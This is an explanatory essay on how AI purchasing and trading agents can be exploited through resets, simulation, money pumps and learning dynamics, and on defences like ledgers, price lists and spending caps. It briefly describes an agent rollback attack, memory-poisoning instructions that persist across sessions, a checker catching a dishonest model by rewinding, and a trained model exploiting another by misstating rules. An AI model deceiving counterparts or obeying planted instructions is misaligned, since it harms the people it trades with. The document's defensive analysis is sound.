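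Zheng and colleagues propose, but have not built, a remedy that would compare each action after a restore with a log of earlier ones. If the agent repeated an old request in different words, it would get the old result back. If it made a new request, someone would have to approve it as a new branch. Like the cryptographic repair, this makes the same request produce the same result. The researchers suggest using a language model to decide whether two requests match, and acknowledge that it could be fooled. For payments, calculating the reference number from the invoice would probably be safer, because a restored agent would send the same number and the bank would recognize the duplicate.

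Restoring only part of an agent's state can also be dangerous. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an attack on Hermes, an agent program that restores files but not the agent's conclusions about them. In the attack, a rollback brings back a malicious version of some files, while the agent keeps the result of a security check on a different version.

### When rewinding helps the checker

The closest application of this theory to AI reverses the roles and uses rewinding to protect the party that does the resetting. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, consider how a person or a weak program can check the work of a powerful AI model it doesn't trust. The model works out a long proof but doesn't reveal it. The checker asks for one small piece, rewinds the model, and asks for another. Since the model has no record of the other questions, it can't adapt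 its answers to them, and a false proof is likely to contradict itself.

One test checked the claim that most of 67 million guesses about a handwritten digit, each based on six pixels, favored a particular answer. The checker typically had to look up only about 76 of them. The method works only if a small share of wrong guesses would not change the result, and its guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind.

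An exploiter that asks separate sessions of a copy related questions has the same power. Guan and colleagues use it to catch a dishonest model, but an exploiter can use it just as well to find a Dutch book.

### Where the analogy with trading agents breaks down

No published work seems to use resettable zero-knowledge to protect a trading agent from an exploiter, so the comparison here is an inference from the cryptographic results.

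The danger of reused coins carries over most directly to AI agents. Suppose the purchasing agent hides its price limit by drawing one at random between $400 and $600 at the start of each session. If the exploiter can reset the agent with the same coins, the limit stays the same, and eight yes-or-no questions locate it to within a dollar. With fresh coins, the limit changes after every reset, so the answers reveal only how the limits are distributed. A language model is less likely than a smart card to repeat itself exactly, because rounding differences on graphics chips can change its output even at a temperature of zero, as Zheng and colleagues note. But if ordinary software draws the limit on a virtual machine, the same limit could recur after a restore.

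Making the other side commit first could also protect AI agents. If a supplier had to submit all its offers before the agent answered any of them, the agent could decide on the three swaps together and avoid the money pump. The supplier could get around this by submitting each swap under a different name.

The rest of the repair helps an agent much less. It limits an attacker who can reset the party to what they could do by holding many ordinary conversations. That is enough to protect a smart card, because ordinary conversations reveal nothing about its key. But a purchasing agent can be exploited through ordinary conversations. Even if the agent derives its random choices from a secret key, an exploiter who keeps rewording a bad offer gets a new chance of acceptance each time.

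Goyal and Sahai's definition of security allows the attacker to run the calculation as many times as it likes, with a new input each time, because a device that can be reset can't count its runs. They therefore call the setting unsuitable for the problem of two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. A millionaire who could reset the other party could work out that party's wealth by entering one amount after another. Even perfect cryptography would not prevent an exploiter from finding an agent's reservation price in the same way.

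There is also no definition of what the agent may reveal. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a statement is true. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends this idea to AI models, allowing the verifier to learn the answer to a task and nothing more. But a purchasing agent has to reveal a choice with every trade, and no one has specified which combinations of choices are harmless to reveal.

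Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that there is no general way to check a result that depends on outside experiments or judgments while hiding the data behind it. For example, a customer can't ask a laboratory to test a secret molecule without revealing the molecule to the laboratory. If the laboratory signs its results, though, the customer can prove that the tests succeeded without revealing the molecule to anyone else. A trading agent can't hide its preferences this way, because the exploiter learns them from the agent's trades.

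Public weights widen the gap further. Cryptographers usually assume that the attacker knows the program and lacks only the key. The purchasing agent's flaw, its two-out-of-three rule, is part of its program, so if the rule comes from open weights, the exploiter has it. The distinction that Barak and colleagues rely on, between having the prover's program and only being able to question it, then largely disappears. An owner could move the rule into private instructions, but an exploiter could still find the cycle with three questions, one about each swap.

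## Consistent answers or random ones as protection

The cryptographic repair makes a smart card give the same reply whenever it receives the same message, but an owner has to decide whether a trading agent should do the same. Consistent answers make it pointless to repeat a refused offer, but an exploiter with an exact copy of the agent can find out in advance what it will do. If the agent answers at random, the exploiter can't use a copy to learn its next answer, but can repeat a refused offer and may get a different one.

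Take the $100 swap that the agent accepts one time in 100. A random agent draws afresh for every offer. Suppose a consistent agent instead always accepts one wording of the offer in 100 and always refuses the rest. With live attempts at 20 cents and queries at 4 cents, an exploiter would pay these amounts on average:

| Cost of finding buyers for the swap | One company | Ten companies with the same agent |
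|---|---|---|
| Random agent | $20 | $200 |
| Consistent agent, no exact copy | $20 | $21.80 |
| Consistent agent, exact copy | $4.20 | $6 |

A consistent agent is easier to exploit than a random one because a wording that works once always works. Consistency helps the owner only against an exploiter that cannot easily reword the offer and has no exact copy of the agent on which to test wordings.

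### What a simulation reveals

How well randomness hides an agent's choice depends on whether the simulator can also reproduce the agent's random draws. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) distinguish *pure-strategy simulation*, which reveals the action the agent will take, including the result of any random draw, from *mixed-strategy simulation*, which reveals only the probability of each action.

Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, and the robot picks each move with probability 1/3. Mixed-strategy simulation doesn't help Alice, because she learns only that the three moves are equally likely. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the robot's next move, so she wins every time.

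Bob could also choose at random among three robots that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. Either kind of simulation then reveals the move, because Bob made the random choice before Alice examined the robot. Similarly, if an owner draws a random price limit once and writes it into the system prompt, an exploiter who copies the prompt can find out the limit.

### How randomness can destroy trust

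Unpredictability can also hurt an honest owner. Kovařík and colleagues imagine that Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000 and can pay $2,000 to simulate it first. The table shows Alice's and Bob's gains in thousands of dollars.

| Alice, Bob | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts partly | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

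Leave out partial trust for now. If Alice can predict the robot's actual move, there is an equilibrium in which both sides profit, as in the earlier example of the AI assistant that managed her savings. If she learns only its probabilities, Bob has a reason to make the robot slightly dishonest. Alice will still trust a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, and Bob gains from the occasional theft. If the robot cooperates with probability p, trusting it is worth

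**20p − 100(1 − p)**

This is zero at p = 100/120, or about 83.3%. Alice would need 85% to recover the $2,000 as well, but she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust the robot, so Bob can lower p to 83.3%. Alice foresees this and doesn't pay for a simulation. Bob's robot would rob her if she trusted it blindly, so she walks out and both get nothing.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the simulated player sees the other's move before choosing its own, mixed-strategy simulation cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both sides. A purchasing agent that reads an offer before answering is in that position. A company that wants suppliers to trust its agent to pay its bills should therefore not randomize whether the agent pays.

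The result changes if Alice can trust partially, by putting her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks, and the robot can't tell that she has done so. She then prefers full trust to partial trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85, or about 88.2%, of the time. Bob wants full trust, so he has a reason to choose that rate, which makes full trust worth about $5,900 to Alice.

With these payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and, the other 8% of the time, a robot that always steals. Alice simulates the robot about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts it partly. She gains about $3,400 on average and Bob about $17,200. A supplier might benefit similarly from being able to start with a small order on credit, provided the buyer's agent can't recognize it as a test.

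### Two boxes and a simulated buyer

An exploiter can also design an offer around the agent's predicted choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced such an offer in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe a version with a simulated buyer in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

A seller offers an agent two closed boxes for $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. Beforehand, the seller lets a copy of the agent choose and puts $3 in the box the copy did not take. If the copy refuses both, the seller puts the $3 in one at random.

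If the copy and the agent have independent coins, the agent should pick a box at random. Half the time it picks the box the copy didn't pick, so it gains $1.50 − $1 = $0.50 on average. If they share coins, the agent always picks the box the copy picked, finds it empty and loses $1, so its best policy is to refuse.

Independent coins are not enough protection if the agent favors one box. If the agent and its copy each take box 1 with probability p, they choose different boxes with probability 2p(1 − p), so the agent's average gain is 6p(1 − p) − 1 dollars. A seller can do better by running many copies and filling the box they choose less often. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) likewise argues that in Newcomb's problem, a related puzzle about predicted choices, several simulations with different random choices predict better than one.

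| Chance that the agent takes its favorite box | Average gain, one copy | Average gain, many copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 70% | $0.26 | −$0.10 |
| 90% | −$0.46 | −$0.70 |
| 100% | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |

A language model asked to "pick at random" may well have a favorite, so an owner should let ordinary software flip the coin.

The seller can also punish randomizing, because a copy may reveal that the agent chooses at random even if it can't reveal what the agent will choose. In another version by Cooper and colleagues, the predictor in effect runs four copies and leaves both boxes empty unless all four do the same thing. An agent that picks a box at random then loses 81 cents on average. The best policy is to refuse about 95% of the time, which earns roughly one cent per offer.

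### An argument against causal decision theory

Oesterheld and Conitzer designed the offer as an argument against *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. In their version, the seller fills every box she predicts the buyer won't take, and both sides know her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

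By the time the buyer chooses, he can't change what is in the boxes. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted neither. He thinks box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so he must give at least one box a chance of 1/2 or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so a buyer who follows causal decision theory pays $1 for it. But whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing $3, so he loses 25 cents on average. A buyer who treats his own choice as evidence about the prediction refuses both boxes and loses nothing.

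The loss becomes certain if the seller adds an earlier offer. On Monday, after making her prediction, she lets the buyer pay 20 cents to cancel Tuesday's sale. He expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept his 20 cents by refusing both offers. The seller doesn't need better information than the buyer, because someone else can make the prediction and fill the boxes without telling her what is inside.

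The prediction also does not have to be very good. If it is right 55% of the time, a prize of $2.10 still looks attractive to the buyer and earns the seller an average of 5.5 cents per sale.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends causal decision theory in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He thinks a buyer should choose an option only if it looks best at the moment of choice, after he has taken his own leaning into account. A buyer who is about to take box 1 has reason to think the money is in box 2, and vice versa, so neither purchase passes this test. On this view, the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how that indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than one who refuses to buy.

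This is a good reply for an agent whose coin flips are fresh and private. If the seller can predict the flips, Schwarz accepts that no choice is stable. He finds refusing intuitively better than buying, but also considers that rationality may give no guidance here. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that standard causal decision theory never requires a buyer to randomize, and that a seller can punish buyers who do.

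Another reply is that the agent might itself be the copy, in which case its choice does affect which box the seller fills. Cooper and colleagues show that, under one way of assigning the probability that the agent is the copy, causal decision theory recommends the 50/50 choice if the coins are independent. If the coins are shared, this approach fails because an agent that might be the real buyer still sees an advantage in taking the box the copy is less likely to take.

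An agent could also learn from its losses. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies a simpler choice between a certain payoff of 1/2 and an option that pays 1 only if the agent's program would choose the certain payoff. The paper's agent keeps testing strategies whose forecast payoff is higher than it expects to get, and rejects those that pay less than forecast. In the long run it takes the certain payoff, and it avoids Dutch books in general. A purchasing agent with memoryless sessions could not learn this way, because it would have no record of which strategies had failed.

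### One unpredictable answer per offer

An owner can try to combine the two kinds of protection by deriving the agent's coins from a secret key, as the repaired smart card does. The company's software would reduce each supplier's email to a standard description, such as "give up C, receive A, pay $100", and calculate the coins from this description and the key, so the same trade always gets the same answer. An exploiter who has a copy of the agent without the key can learn that it accepts 1% of such offers, but not whether it will accept a particular one. One attempt earns the exploiter 80 cents on average, and a second attempt at the same trade earns nothing.

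As with a list of refused swaps, the weak point is deciding which offers count as the same. If a one-cent price change counts as a new trade, the exploiter can get a hundred answers by asking about every price from $100 down to $99.01. Rounding prices to the nearest $5 would stop this, but the exploiter could still vary the delivery date or the warranty if the trade's description includes them.

The agent must also see only the standard description. If it reads the original email, rewording the email can change its answer even when the coins stay the same. Hiding the email would also remove the kind of irrelevant remarks that made models' probabilities less coherent in Andrews and Sarkar's tests. But the agent would miss anything useful that the description left out, such as a supplier's warning about a factory closure.

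The exploiter may also get the key, for instance from a snapshot of the machine that runs the agent. It can then test offers on the copy until one is accepted, which lowers its average cost for the first company to $4.20. Keeping the key on a separate machine makes it harder to steal. Replacing the key makes a stolen one useless, but any offer the agent previously refused could then be accepted.

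A fixed answer is dangerous when the other side profits from guessing it. If the seller of the boxes makes the same offer every day, the agent will always pick the same box. After one sale the seller knows which box to leave empty, and the agent loses $1 on every later sale. Adding the date to the calculation fixes this but gives the exploiter a new chance at the $100 swap every morning. The company needs fixed answers for ordinary offers and fresh ones for guessing games, so its software has to tell ordinary offers from guessing games.

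In repeated games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as guessing games, a short secret seed can provide enough randomness for many rounds against opponents with limited computing power. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) shows that this works provided that secure pseudorandom generators exist, as cryptographers generally assume. If they don't exist, an opponent can efficiently exploit a player who uses too little randomness. If players have unlimited computing power and optimal play requires randomness, the amount they need grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper extends *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011), which studied a coin-guessing game.

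A key doesn't help if the agent's trades lose money on average. Choosing a box at random works because a box costs $1 and is worth $1.50 on average. But suppose an agent has betting quotients of 0.6 for a shipment arriving and 0.6 for it not arriving, and buys one of the two tickets at random. It pays 60 cents for a half chance of $1, so it loses 10 cents on average whether or not the shipment arrives.

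Randomizing doesn't fix cyclic preferences either. If the purchasing agent flips a fresh coin to decide whether to accept each $1 swap, the exploiter needs an average of six live attempts per cycle instead of three, but still keeps $1.80 of every $3. With keyed answers, the agent has a one-in-eight chance of accepting all three swaps, in which case the exploiter can repeat the cycle for as long as the key lasts. If the agent refuses a swap, the exploiter can try a slightly different price.

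### Whether models repeat themselves

A keyed design assumes that the same model gives the same answer given the same input and coins. Hosted models often don't, because rounding differences can change an answer even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces these differences mainly to servers that process several customers' requests together. An answer can depend on how busy the server is, because the number of requests processed together affects the order in which the machine adds numbers, and so how it rounds them.

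In the company's test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, according to a forum summary of the work with the same title, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. With code that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. An owner can therefore get repeatable answers, at least on its own machines, if it accepts slower responses.

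How much the answers vary depends on the model and the machine. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. These are old models, and two differently worded answers may contain the same decision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the type or number of GPUs can also change the answers. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. An exploiter that runs an open model on its own GPUs may therefore fail to reproduce the deployed agent's answer, even with the same random numbers.

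Numerical noise makes exact prediction harder but offers little protection against a clear flaw. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the noise had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. If the purchasing agent strongly favors a swap, it will probably accept the swap on any machine. If it is undecided, noise may give a persistent exploiter the second chance the owner wanted to prevent. Keeping the list of past answers described earlier avoids this problem.

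### Randomized defenses of image classifiers

Researchers faced a similar choice when they tried to protect image classifiers from *adversarial examples*, pictures with small changes that make a program mislabel them. Many defenses added random noise to each picture before classifying it. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argued in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that this could make matters worse, because an attacker can resubmit the same picture until the noise happens to help. They called this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If the noise is fixed, resubmitting the same picture gives the same result.

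Lucas and colleagues compared three randomized defenses with versions that used the same noise every time. The first defense takes a vote over several noisy copies of a picture. With at least five copies, fixing the noise made almost no difference to an optimized attack, even though the attacker knew the noise. The second compares pictures with a model of normal images, and its two versions gave nearly identical results. The third uses an image generator to clean the picture. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with a single noise pattern, but alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and three patterns restored it fully.

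These experiments used small pictures, and mislabeling a picture is different from accepting a bad trade. Still, they suggest that predictability does little harm when a defense is strong for other reasons, as a purchasing agent's would be if it had a sound scoring rule.

The same paper cites earlier evidence that randomness does help against attackers who can only send queries and watch the results. An exploiter without a copy of the agent is in that position when it tries to improve an offer. It needs one attempt to learn whether a new wording works on a consistent agent, but with a random agent it would need 184 live attempts, costing $36.80, to estimate the wording's acceptance rate to within 10 percentage points.

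## Memory and commitments that span sessions

The purchasing agent can be led around the cycle whether its answers are fixed or random, because each $1 swap looks like an improvement when the session has no record of the others. If the agent has a record of what the company gave up earlier, it can recognize where the swaps are leading.

### Remembering refused options

A simple rule for using such a record is "never take an option worse than one already turned down", where giving something up in a swap counts as turning it down. Suppose the agent starts with contract A and prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, even after paying a few dollars. It pays $1 to swap A for B, and so turns down A. Swapping B for C would leave it holding C and $2 poorer than at the start. It would rather have A and its original money, so it refuses and keeps B.

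The company's software can apply a weaker version without consulting the agent's preferences. It treats one position as worse than another only if the contract is the same and the company has paid more:

1. Keep track of the current contract and the total paid in swap fees.
2. When an offer arrives, work out what both would be if the agent accepted.
3. If the ledger lists the same contract at a lower total, refuse.
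4. Otherwise let the agent decide, and enter the position it turns down in the ledger.

The ledger lists A at $0 after the first swap and B at $1 after the second. The third swap would bring back A at $3, so the software blocks it.

| | New session for each offer, no shared ledger | Ledger shared by all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on the agent's preferences | Never stops, $3 lost per cycle | Stops at the second swap, with B and $1 poorer |
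| Software that compares only money | Never stops, $3 lost per cycle | Stops at the third swap, with C and $2 poorer |

The rule based on preferences stops sooner, but a cycle can leave the agent with no choice the rule allows. Suppose the exploiter offers C a second time. Accepting would give the agent something it considers worse than A, which it turned down. Refusing would leave it with B, which it considers worse than C, and it has turned down C too. So the owner has to add that the agent keeps what it has when both choices break the rule.

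If three warehouses receive their offers at the same moment, their parallel sessions may all check the ledger before any of them has written to it. So the software has to process the offers one at a time and track the company's contracts as a whole. It would then refuse the third swap, because that swap would leave the company with one of each contract again and $3 less.

A purchasing agent has to search its ledger by contract, because a search by partner alone would miss a cycle spread over three supplier names. The trading agents in *TradeWar* (2026) record each deal's counterpart, terms, signing status and outcome, and look up past deals by partner and product. Old entries also need to expire, because a contract that was a bad deal at $1 in March may be a bargain at $5 in June. If entries expire after 90 days, an exploiter who waits them out could complete about four cycles a year and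 collect $12.

An exploiter can also take $2 from each of many companies and move on. If two live attempts at each company cost 40 cents, it keeps $1.60 per company and would need 39 companies, instead of 26, to recover the $62 of costs in the earlier example. Only records shared between companies would help against this.

### Agents that cannot rank their options

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defends the rule about refused options for agents with *incomplete preferences*. Suppose the agent cannot rank contract A against contract D, from a local supplier. If it were indifferent between them, a dollar off either one would make it prefer that one. If a dollar makes no difference, the agent has a *preferential gap*. An exploiter can offer it D in exchange for A, then offer A back in exchange for D and $1. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may end up with A again but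 $1 poorer.

However, an agent that follows the rule refuses to buy back A. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A minus $1 to D.

Thornley argues that the rule never conflicts with an agent's preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it reasons backwards. Such an agent would give up A for a choice between X and Y only if at least one of them was no worse than A. If the rule excludes X for being worse than A, then Y must be no worse than A. The agent can't prefer X to Y, because it prefers A to X and would therefore prefer A to Y. The rule could contradict itself for the purchasing agent because that agent's preferences aren't transitive.

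Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, in which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He accepts that this policy would block his argument against incomplete preferences if rationality required agents to follow it, but he doesn't see why departing from the plan would be irrational. As with memory, he argues that a lost chance to keep A for free shouldn't affect the agent's choice now.

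Both could be right. An owner can build an agent that follows the rule even if rationality doesn't require it to. Thornley's argument matters more to an owner because it shows that the agent can follow the rule without giving up anything it prefers.

### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen defended a stronger policy called *resolute choice*, in which an agent sticks to its plan even when it would otherwise prefer to abandon it. In one pump, the exploiter first asks for $1 to go away, then offers a free swap to C, then a free swap to B. A resolute agent can plan to refuse everything and keep A for free. An agent with the same preferences pays the dollar if it expects to give in later. The best argument for resolute choice is that the resolute agent does better by standards that both agents share.

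Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and finds none of them a good reply to money-pump arguments. If the agent acts against its preferences, it refuses B at the last step although it prefers B to A and nothing else it cares about is at stake. The plan was a good way to avoid paying $1, but by the last step the agent is no longer being asked to pay. If the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan, the change suggests something was wrong with the original ones. The agent could also care about not being money-pumped for its own sake, but Gustafsson compares this to worrying about a sunk cost.

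In another version, adopting a plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. Gustafsson objects that people who make plans can still break them. He adds that the original problem didn't include the option of binding oneself. An exploiter could also make that option unattractive by attaching a cost to it.

The first objection doesn't apply to commitments enforced by software. If the company's payment system rejects a swap, the agent can't make it, whatever the agent prefers at the time. The second objection still stands as a point about rationality, since blocking a payment doesn't make cyclic preferences more reasonable. But the company wants to keep its money, and it doesn't have to defend its agent's preferences. Gustafsson says that he is defending money-pump arguments, not money pumps as effective ways to exploit people.

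Cost is the more serious objection in practice. An exploiter that arrives after the owner has set up the software can't charge for the commitment, but the commitment may block good trades. Suppose the company receives ten honest offers a year that would each save it $50 for a $1 fee. A ban on swap fees would cost it $490 a year, while 26 cycles of the pump would cost it $78. The ledger is cheaper than the ban because it blocks only a return to an earlier position on worse terms.

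The commitment also has to cover the whole plan. If the software blocks only payments, the agent in the example can't pay the exploiter to go away. It then foresees that it would accept B at the last step, so it takes the free swap to C, which it ranks below A. The exploiter gets no money, but the company still ends up with a contract its agent likes less than the one it had.

A commitment that exists only as text in the agent's context is much weaker. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) gave models lists of facts and commitments to maintain in interactive stories despite attempts to derail them. The best model, GPT-5.2, lasted 20 turns in only 42% of runs. Newer models may do better, and a ban on one kind of payment is easier to maintain than a consistent story. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that promise to do things their software gives them no way to do. A memoryless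 purchasing agent would be doing this if it promised to remember a supplier's price next week.

### Safeguards that need no memory in the agent

A price list for all sessions can prevent the cycle without any record of past trades. The company gives each contract a value v, and the agent pays no more for a swap than the difference in value. Around the cycle, these differences cancel:

**[v(B) − v(A)] + [v(C) − v(B)] + [v(A) − v(C)] = 0**

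If A is worth $100, B $104 and C $106, the agent will pay up to $4 to swap A for B and up to $2 to swap B for C, but it must receive at least $6 to swap C for A. The list of values also works for simultaneous sessions. It protects the agent better than a ranking does, because even an agent with a consistent ranking can have prices that conflict.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found that several coding agents without persistent memory already load user-written instructions that they never edit. A price list could be loaded the same way. But the company should be careful when changing the list. If Monday's list puts B $4 above A and Tuesday's puts A $4 above B, the agent may pay a total of $8 to swap A for B and back again.

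A spending cap needs a running total, but the payment system can keep it. The exploiter in the earlier example needs 26 cycles, or $78, to break even, so a cap of $75 a year on swap fees would stop it just before that point. The exploiter could still use up the allowance and leave none for honest offers.

Reviewing the accounts limits how long the pump runs, though it doesn't prevent the first losses. At one cycle a day, a monthly review would come after about 30 cycles, when the exploiter had made a $10 profit. A weekly review would come after seven, when the exploiter was still $45.20 short of breaking even.

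| Safeguard | Most the company loses to the $1 swaps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Price list | Nothing | Wrong or outdated values |
| Shared ledger | $2 before entries expire | The same contract under a new description |
| Cap of $75 a year | $75 a year | Honest swaps also stop at the cap |
| Weekly review, one cycle a day | $21 | Faster cycles |

The price list looks like the best first choice if the company can put a value on every contract. The others are useful when it can't, or when the list contains a mistake.

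### Whether agents use what they remember

Researchers added stored beliefs to language models before today's agents existed. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), an early version of *BeliefBank* (2021), left the model unchanged and stored its answers outside it. A constraint solver reversed stored answers that clashed strongly with others, and a second mechanism queried the model again with relevant stored beliefs in its context. The system's answers became more consistent and accurate. The purchasing company needs something similar, since a store outside the model can bring together answers from separate sessions. But someone had to supply the solver's logical constraints, much as someone has to decide which contracts the ledger should treat as the same.

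*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, says developers first added memory to agents mainly to keep them consistent over long periods. Results since then have been mixed. *Memory as Belief* (2026) compared several methods on five benchmarks and found that some did worse than having no memory, possibly because they retrieved records that looked related but didn't help. An agent can also retrieve the right record and fail to use it. In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (2026), an agent remembers a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing.

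The closest evidence on buying comes from *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), in which 18 models ran online stores for a simulated year. When an agent's context neared its limit, the software deleted the oldest material, but the agent could keep up to 20 notes that were not deleted. Across 8,647 purchases in which a model bought the same item again from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of negotiating lower prices as the year went on. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers.

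These agents wrote their own notes and decided when to read them. A ledger that the software checks before every swap doesn't rely on the agent to do either. The results are therefore a reason to use ordinary software to keep and check records where the rule is simple enough.

### Records that others can corrupt

Memory also lets one bad session affect later ones, whereas an agent without memory starts each session afresh. *MemHarmBench* (2026) studies instructions that an agent picks up from outside content, saves among its own rules and still obeys in later sessions. It distinguishes between seeing an instruction, storing it and being influenced by it when making decisions, since an agent may store a bad instruction and never act on it.

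*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes using a record's source to limit how much it can change an agent's beliefs. The purchasing company could go further and let only its own payment system write to the ledger. A supplier's claim that the company once paid $90 for a contract would then not change the ledger. This protects the record of past trades, but the agent may also store useful information from suppliers, such as delivery times, and those notes would remain open to manipulation.

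### Exploiting the way an agent learns

An agent that remembers results can learn from them, and a seller that can predict how it learns may profit. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies buyers that use *no-regret* algorithms, which over many rounds do almost as well as the best single fixed choice would have done. Many of these algorithms are also *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose an option whose total past payoff is well below that of the best option.

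Suppose a buyer can purchase one part in each of 1,200 rounds. The part is worth 25 cents to the buyer half the time, 50 cents a quarter of the time and $1 a quarter of the time. The buyer keeps a separate running total for each of these values. The seller gives the part away for 600 rounds, then charges $1.

| Value of the part | Buyer's gain while it is free | Buyer's gain at $1 | Round in which the total reaches zero |
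|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 25 cents | −75 cents | 800 |
| 50 cents | 50 cents | −50 cents | 1,200 |
| $1 | $1 | Nothing | Never |

The buyer keeps paying $1 for a part worth 50 cents because its gains from the free period keep the total payoff from buying positive. The seller earns $200 between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and another $200 in the last 400 rounds, when it buys half the time. The best fixed price would have earned $300 instead of $400. Braverman and colleagues show that a seller using more elaborate offers can take almost the full value of the parts, which is $600 here. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several buyers.

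The seller isn't strictly an exploiter, because it knows the price will jump and the buyer doesn't. The buyer's mistake is also less obvious than it looks, since the first high prices could have been a temporary anomaly. Braverman and colleagues propose that the buyer also check how it would have done if it had acted as though the part were worth less. A buyer for whom the part is worth 50 cents would then learn from its own behavior in the 25-cent case, where it stopped buying at round 800. The seller can do essentially no better against such a buyer than by charging the best fixed price.

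*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that the problem also arises in games where the learner's payoffs never change. In a slightly simplified version of the paper's example, a strategist chooses a row and a learner chooses a column. Each cell gives the strategist's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
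| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the strategist committed to a fixed mixture of rows and the learner played its best response, the strategist would get at most 0. Instead, the strategist plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner soon settles on Left. After the switch to Bottom, Left's total payoff quickly turns negative, and the learner moves to Right, whose total is 0. The learner could now earn 1 per round from Middle, but Middle's total is −500 at the switch and doesn't catch up with Right's until the end. The strategist gains nearly 1,000.

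A learner with no *swap regret* avoids this. For each choice, it checks whether a different one would have been better in the rounds where it made that choice. In the rounds where it chose Right, Middle would have been better, so it would switch. Deng and colleagues prove that a strategist can't gain significantly from changing its play over time against such a learner. The same holds against any no-regret learner if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. An agent that can only accept or refuse a repeated $1 swap, and learns from the money it loses, would therefore learn to refuse. This result doesn't cover the buyer of parts, which also had just two choices but whose needs changed from round to round.

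Protecting each learner separately may not protect them as a group. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) proves that someone can manipulate two learners jointly even if neither has swap regret. A company with several learning agents could be manipulated this way.

It is unclear whether language-model agents learn predictably enough for these schemes to work. Most models in *E-Commerce Bench* barely seemed to learn from past prices. But an agent that never adapts can also be exploited. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a small Qwen model trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B in a negotiation game and began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, sometimes by misstating the rules. The same kind of training produced cooperation when the other agents reciprocated cooperation and retaliated against selfish play.

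### When more memory hurts both sides

Memory can also destroy trust. The investment bot described by Berker and colleagues behaves well if it can't tell whether a customer's free trial is over. With the small payoff in their example set at 0.1, the possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Bot | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer walks out | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bot cheats during the trial | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bot cheats after the trial | 3 | 0 |
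| Bot never cheats | 2 | 1 |

A bot without memory has to behave honestly with the same probability p in both periods. If the customer trusts it, its expected payoff is

**2p² + 3p(1 − p) = 3p − p²**

This is highest at p = 1, so the bot is always honest, and the two sides get 2 and 1. If the bot has a memory, the customer expects it to cheat after the trial and leaves, so the two sides get 0 and 0.1. A payment system that stopped the bot from taking the money would restore trust without erasing the bot's memory, if the customer could verify that the system worked.

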